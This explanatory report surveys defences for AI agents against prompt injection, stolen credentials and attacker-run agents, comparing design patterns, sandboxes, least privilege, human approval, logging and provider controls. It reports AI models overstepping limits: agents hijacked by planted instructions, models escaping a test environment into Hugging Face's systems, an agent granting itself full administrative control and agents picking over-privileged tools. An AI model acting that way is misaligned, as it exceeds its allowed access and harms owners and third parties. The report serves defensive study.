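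*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a newer design that lets an agent continue planning after it has read something. The agent must write its actions in a programming language whose checks reject forbidden operations. In tests on a simulated team chat, a model that read untrusted text was also restricted to the privileges of whoever supplied the text. David C recommends the same principle, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, an agent reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what its owner would let that stranger do.

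The usual AgentDojo attacks could no longer test such a design, because the four recent models that Zhou and colleagues used resisted all 105 attacks even without a policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing the agent's task with the planted instruction, as if the model always obeyed. *AgentDyn* (2026), the source of the practice tasks for PIPETTE, also describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

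| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

Each percentage is out of 735 attacked runs. The policy stopped every attack, but with it the agent failed between a third and 44% of the tasks that it would otherwise have completed. The design still completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

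Whether the policy is worth the loss in completed tasks depends on how often the model follows planted instructions without it. If the model followed a hypothetical 0.5% of them, and 42% of those led to a successful attack, about 0.2% of attempts would succeed without the policy. Someone whose agent tidies a reading list might accept that risk so that the agent completes more tasks, but a company might not if its agent can publish software to thousands of customers.

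### Simpler restrictions

CaMeL is an example of one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted input, and some are much easier to build than others.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
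| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Alter the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included |
| Two models | The planning model handles outside text only by reference | Corrupt the text that the planner passes along |
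| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Alter the contents of an action |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

Under Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a single session: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that could delete records without sending anything out. An agent that only reads strangers' messages and posts in public follows the rule, but a hijacker could still use it to post lies.

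An owner can also let an agent start with all its tools and remove some when it reads untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof checker to show that the software must remove those tools no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and must not give them back. Removing them just before the agent opens a secret file is too late, because the agent may already have other private information in its memory.

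Dongol's proof covers leaks of private data by agents that plan before they read outside text. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the imaginary one wouldn't. For example, suppose an assistant tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its owner is free. An attacker gains nothing by getting those times through prompt injection, but does gain by getting the owner's password reset code. The proof doesn't cover a hijacking that deletes files without leaking anything. A system that blocked every action would also pass, so owners have to test usefulness separately.

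### Enforcement by the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that restricts agents at the level of the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. Argus records the user's task and compares it with what the agent does on the computer. If an operation doesn't fit the task, Argus stops it and tells the agent, which can look for another way to finish. Argus ends the session only after a limited number of retries.

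The researchers tested Argus in November 2026 with four models, using 126 attack runs and 43 ordinary ones. It stopped 74.1% of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness, so Argus reduces usefulness far less than CaMeL's checks do. But unlike a fixed plan, it relies on a judgement of whether an operation fits the user's request, which can be wrong.

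Owners can add Argus to an existing agent on a Linux computer without changing the model or the agent's code. A defence of this kind probably does more to protect the computer, and the files and keys on it, than to prevent misuse of accounts that the agent is supposed to use. If a hijacked agent deletes messages through a connected mail service, for example, the deletion happens on the mail company's computers, where Argus isn't running.

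### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

None of these results contradicts David C's view that developers may never fully fix prompt injection in the model itself. Even the success rates near 0.1% in recent system cards apply only to particular attacks and don't guarantee similar results against others. CaMeL leaves the model unchanged and gets its guarantee by limiting the consequences of the model's mistakes, as David C recommends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they propose agents that do less.

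David C adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Programmers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks, and have since made such attacks rare.

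Even a perfect version of CaMeL would trust the user's request, because it derives its plan from that request. It would not have detected the instruction in the tampered Amazon Q extension as malicious, because the instruction was supposed to reach the agent as if the user had written it. It also would not help against someone with a stolen token, who bypasses the agent.

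## Which safeguards limit harm beyond the machine

Owners also need safeguards that reduce the loss after an attack succeeds. Backups and spare computers mainly limit damage to the machine. Narrow permissions, short-lived keys and spending caps protect the owner's data and accounts. Many of these measures also protect third parties, but only if the owner applies them, and an owner who uses the agent to attack others won't apply them.

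### Backups, spare computers and sandboxes

An owner with a backup can restore files that an agent has wiped. Running the agent on a spare computer keeps it away from the files on the owner's main one, and a sandbox can do the same on a single machine. None of these safeguards stops the agent from using accounts elsewhere. If a hijacked agent sends an email from inside a sandbox, the mail service accepts its token and delivers the message.

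Backups can also restore records on other companies' computers if the agent can't reach the copies. PocketOS recovered its bookings this way. But an attacker has more reason than a malfunctioning agent to target the copies. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the activist who attacked political parties also tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

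Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a manual page for Claude Code, compares six options. The simplest restricts the commands the agent runs, but not its file-editing tools or its connectors to other services. The other five enclose the whole agent.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the chipmaker's security testers, recommends enforcing the restrictions in the operating system. Agents often write a short program and run it. A check on the agent's requests covers only the command that starts the program, while the operating system can restrict everything the program does afterwards. NVIDIA also advises blocking the agent from changing its own settings files, even if the user approves the change. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could leave an instruction there that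 later runs outside the sandbox.

A capable agent may also escape the environment meant to contain it. Before OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would escape.

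### Network limits and withheld credentials

A sandbox protects more than the machine if it also restricts where the agent can send data. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file and network restrictions depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the owner's keys to an attacker, and without file limits, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

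The sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. The online version of Claude Code does this when it works on a project stored on GitHub:

1. The agent receives a limited credential for a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and passes on its requests.
2. To save its changes to GitHub, the agent sends them to the proxy with this credential.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes are going to the permitted branch, a separate copy of the project's code.
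4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards it.

A hijacker who controls this agent can't copy the real token, but can still put harmful code in the permitted branch. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox without any other credentials and adding only those the current task requires.

Network limits fail when a permitted destination is also useful to the attacker. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. For example, an agent that handles email must reach the mail service, which will deliver a stolen document to anyone. The owner would also have to restrict the recipients.

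In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced requests for permission by 84%. This figure measures convenience and does not show how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official advice on agent security is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners released on 1 May 2026. Their countries belong to an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes. The guidance divides the risks into five categories:

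- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- Design and configuration: for example, a system checks permissions at startup and never again.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structure: a fault or attack spreads through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can work out why the system acted as it did or who was responsible.

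The agencies' hypothetical purchasing agent, whose attacker altered contracts and approved payments, lacked several of these safeguards. The organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only when it introduced the agent. Other agents came to trust all its output. The same attack would have done much less harm if the agent could read contracts but not change them, and if a person had to approve payments. Because the example is invented, it can't show how often such attacks happen or how many these measures would prevent.

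The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider whether to drop a repetitive, low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

This advice would rule out many of the tasks people want agents for, such as answering email, which requires access to a mailbox. Giving agents more freedom may also increase output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among its business customers, developers who used an automatic check instead of approving each action proposed about 25% more code changes. These developers may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. When Zhou and colleagues enforced strict policies in their tests, agents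 failed a third or more of the tasks they would otherwise have completed.

The agencies don't estimate how much less useful their restrictions make an agent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate issued its own, less restrictive advice to start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's access and autonomy as confidence grows. An owner who follows this advice still has to decide whether giving the agent access to each new account is worth the risk.

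### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, lists five levels at which developers can apply it. For an agent that pays an invoice, they might work like this:

- Tools: the agent has a payment tool but no tool for deleting records.
- Steps: it can use the payment tool only when the task calls for a payment.
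- Details: the amount and recipient have to match the approved invoice.
- Data: the tool returns only what the agent needs, with sensitive fields removed.
- Delegation: any helper agent gets only the access its part of the task requires.

These restrictions require working out in advance what the task needs. The PAuth system derives permissions from the user's ordinary-language request. But requests can be ambiguous, and an attacker who manipulates the prompt may obtain broader permissions than the user intended. The review therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented.

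Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one was enough, and did so more after a temporary failure. An instruction in the prompt helped only a little after such failures. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that combining such an instruction with information about each tool's privileges was consistently more effective.

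An agent that chose its tools better would avoid accidents, but a hijacked agent may use the most powerful tool because the attacker told it to. The surrounding software therefore has to withhold that tool.

People also grant too much access for convenience. The Five Eyes guidance mentions calendar agents that can read everyone's meetings and email assistants that can write to any inbox. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that its automatic check blocked the action.

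### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys and listing it in a registry. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. If an agent uses its owner's login instead, the owner can't cut it off without losing access too. A separate identity doesn't prevent hijacking, because a hijacked agent still presents genuine keys.

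The agencies also recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A 24-hour key stolen at a random point in its life would have at least three hours left 87.5% of the time, while a one-hour key would always expire sooner.

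This advantage disappears if the thief can get more keys. The Drift thief had refresh tokens, and some attackers in the September report created new keys inside victims' accounts to keep access after the victims replaced the old ones. Other criminals left malware on people's computers to collect each new login. Short-lived credentials therefore work best if they can't be used to create others and the computer that receives them is free of malware.

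### Limits and delays

A spending limit reduces the loss even when nobody notices the hijacking for weeks. If an agent can spend at most S dollars a day and the owner takes d days to notice, the loss is at most:

S × d

An owner who sets a spending limit of $50 a day could still lose $1,500 before noticing the charges on a monthly card statement. A prepaid card with $200 on it would cap the loss at $200 however long the owner took to notice. The bank or card company has to enforce the limit, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore a limit written in its instructions. The owner should also switch off automatic top-ups, which let some OpenCode users lose more than their original balance.

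Limits on sending are less effective. A limit of 20 emails a day would hamper a spam campaign, but it wouldn't stop an agent from leaking an entire customer list in one email. A single software release can also reach thousands of people, as it did in the attack on Cline.

For actions like these, an owner might prefer a delay. A service could keep deleted records recoverable for a week, or hold a new software release for an hour while it notifies the owner. The agent that erased PocketOS's database finished too quickly for anyone to react. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

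A delay is useless if nobody reads the notification, and it can do harm if the release contains an urgent security fix. If an email contains private data, the delay also has to come before the agent sends it.

### Human approval

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. This works only if the person reads the request and understands what the action would do.

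Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with Claude Code, without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

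Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose valuable files were at risk. Anthropic also used the study to justify making the automatic check the default. Still, its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the study. Users approve 97% of permission requests, although most of those requests are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to an occasional decision about a whole task.

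People did better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Most of what they let through may not have seemed harmful. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the other six.

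Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third were for unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what an owner faces when an agent is hijacked. Neither experiment tested whether people would notice an attacker's request that looked like part of their task.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Setting rules in advance can therefore protect people from their own later approvals, but only if they choose "never" for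 some actions.

Reports of real accidents also suggest that users tire of reviewing agents' requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, someone who approves a command to run a script can't tell from the command what the script will do.

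Few products offer a middle ground between constantly asking the user for permission and deciding automatically. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most relied on frequent prompts or on an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. They also reviewed 21 research proposals, none of which fully achieved the three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model.

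Automatic review can miss attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Code's check with synthetic attacks, and the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Human approval is probably best reserved for a few decisions with serious consequences, after software has blocked the actions that should never happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators should decide when to require approval, because an agent that decides for itself could skip it. An approval step in the agent's own software doesn't stop someone who uses a stolen token outside that software.

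### Logging and rapid revocation

Logs help an owner notice an attack, work out what the attacker reached and decide which keys to cancel. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything that goes into and comes out of the model. Recording that much can produce enormous, repetitive logs, making the important entries hard to find. A hijacked agent's actions can also look legitimate, as the hypothetical purchasing agent illustrates.

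An attacker may try to erase the evidence. In another example from the Five Eyes guidance, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs updates to clean up the firewall's logs too, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

After finding an attack, the owner has to stop the agent and revoke its access at every service it uses, which is much faster with a list of each agent's accounts and keys. Changing one password may not be enough. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report registered its own devices in victims' accounts, so victims also had to find and remove those devices.

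Revoking access quickly matters because thieves can copy data quickly. In one breach in the same report, attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours, far less time than Salesloft and Salesforce took to revoke the Drift tokens.

### Agents that attackers run

When the attacker owns the agent, none of these precautions restrains it, because the attacker chooses its permissions and approves its actions. The targets can still limit their losses by keeping backups, granting narrow permissions and revoking access quickly. The company that provides the model may also be able to intervene.

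A provider can look for signs of misuse in the requests that reach its servers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve the company's safeguards. The cases in Anthropic's reports show that this can interrupt attackers' operations, though often after they have stolen data.

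Bans work less well against attackers who use other people's accounts. The activist in the September report had a tool that rotated through stolen keys, so its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. The Russian-speaking extortionist switched to a victim's keys as soon as he obtained them. Blocking a stolen key stops the attacker from using it but also interrupts the owner's work. The attack agent that Markovic described uses exposed models, including some on servers that no AI company monitors.

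Providers can also restrict their most capable tools to people they have vetted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting its emphasis from what models can do to who can use them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), there were three levels of access in May:

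| Access | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Anyone | General work, with limits on risky security requests |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as studying malware and checking that repairs work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders, with stronger checks | Specialised work, such as authorised attempts to break into a system |

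OpenAI said defenders with trusted access still couldn't use GPT-5.5 for activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. It also required stronger login security, because a stolen account would give a criminal the defender's privileges.

Vetting can confirm a person's identity more easily than their permission to test a particular system. Identity checks can also fail. The Russian-speaking extortionist had software that bypassed them to create verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. But he tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, which is some evidence that restricted access can keep a determined criminal out.

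A provider can also protect people who don't use its models by sharing threat data. It can warn victims and give other companies technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which those companies can then block. Anthropic published many such traces in September, after critics complained that its 2025 espionage report contained none. But traces go out of date when attackers change their tools, and the Russian espionage group had automated those changes.

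### Models that attackers can download

None of these controls works on a model that an attacker runs on their own hardware, where the developer can't see it. People can also remove such a model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face offered more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety filters removed. Many of these models may be too weak to run a serious attack.

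Withdrawing a tool doesn't remove existing copies. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of its AI tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers used it to automate attacks, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent versions remain available.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a Five Eyes warning from June as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users. The version in the Risky Business newsletter adds that downloadable models were speeding up experts' work but couldn't yet run entire campaigns on request. That assessment may already be out of date, because agents did almost all the work in the autumn campaign against 1,200 websites, partly with models from DeepSeek, which publishes its models for download.

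Provider controls still have some value while the most capable models are available only through companies' servers. Criminals went to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude in 2026, which suggests they didn't consider free models an adequate substitute. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that downloadable models are catching up, so potential victims will increasingly have to rely on their own security.

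### Safeguards compared

In the table, T means an entry is supported by tests, I by incidents, and J only by expert judgement, including reasoning from how the safeguard works. A dash means the safeguard does little or nothing there. All victims of attacker-run agents count as third parties. Tests support only three of the rows, and the tests of human approval mostly show how often it fails.

| Safeguard | Hijacking | Stolen access | Attacker-run agent | Machine damage | Owner's data and accounts | Third parties |
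|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups the agent can't reach | J | J | J | J | I | I |
| Spare computer | J | – | – | J | J, local files only | – |
| Sandbox with network limits and no credentials | J | J | – | J | J | J |
| Least privilege, enforced by software | T | I | J | J | T | J |
| Separate identities and short-lived credentials | – | J | J | – | J | J |
| Spending and sending limits | J | J | – | – | J | J |
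| Delays and ways to undo actions | J | J | – | J | J | J |
| Human approval | T, weak | – | – | I, weak | T, weak | J |
| Automatic review of actions | T | – | – | J | T | J |
| Logging and rapid revocation | J | I | J | – | I | I |
| Provider monitoring and account bans | – | I | I | – | I | I |
| Vetted access to cyber capabilities | – | – | J | – | – | J |
| Shared threat data | – | J | J | – | J | J |
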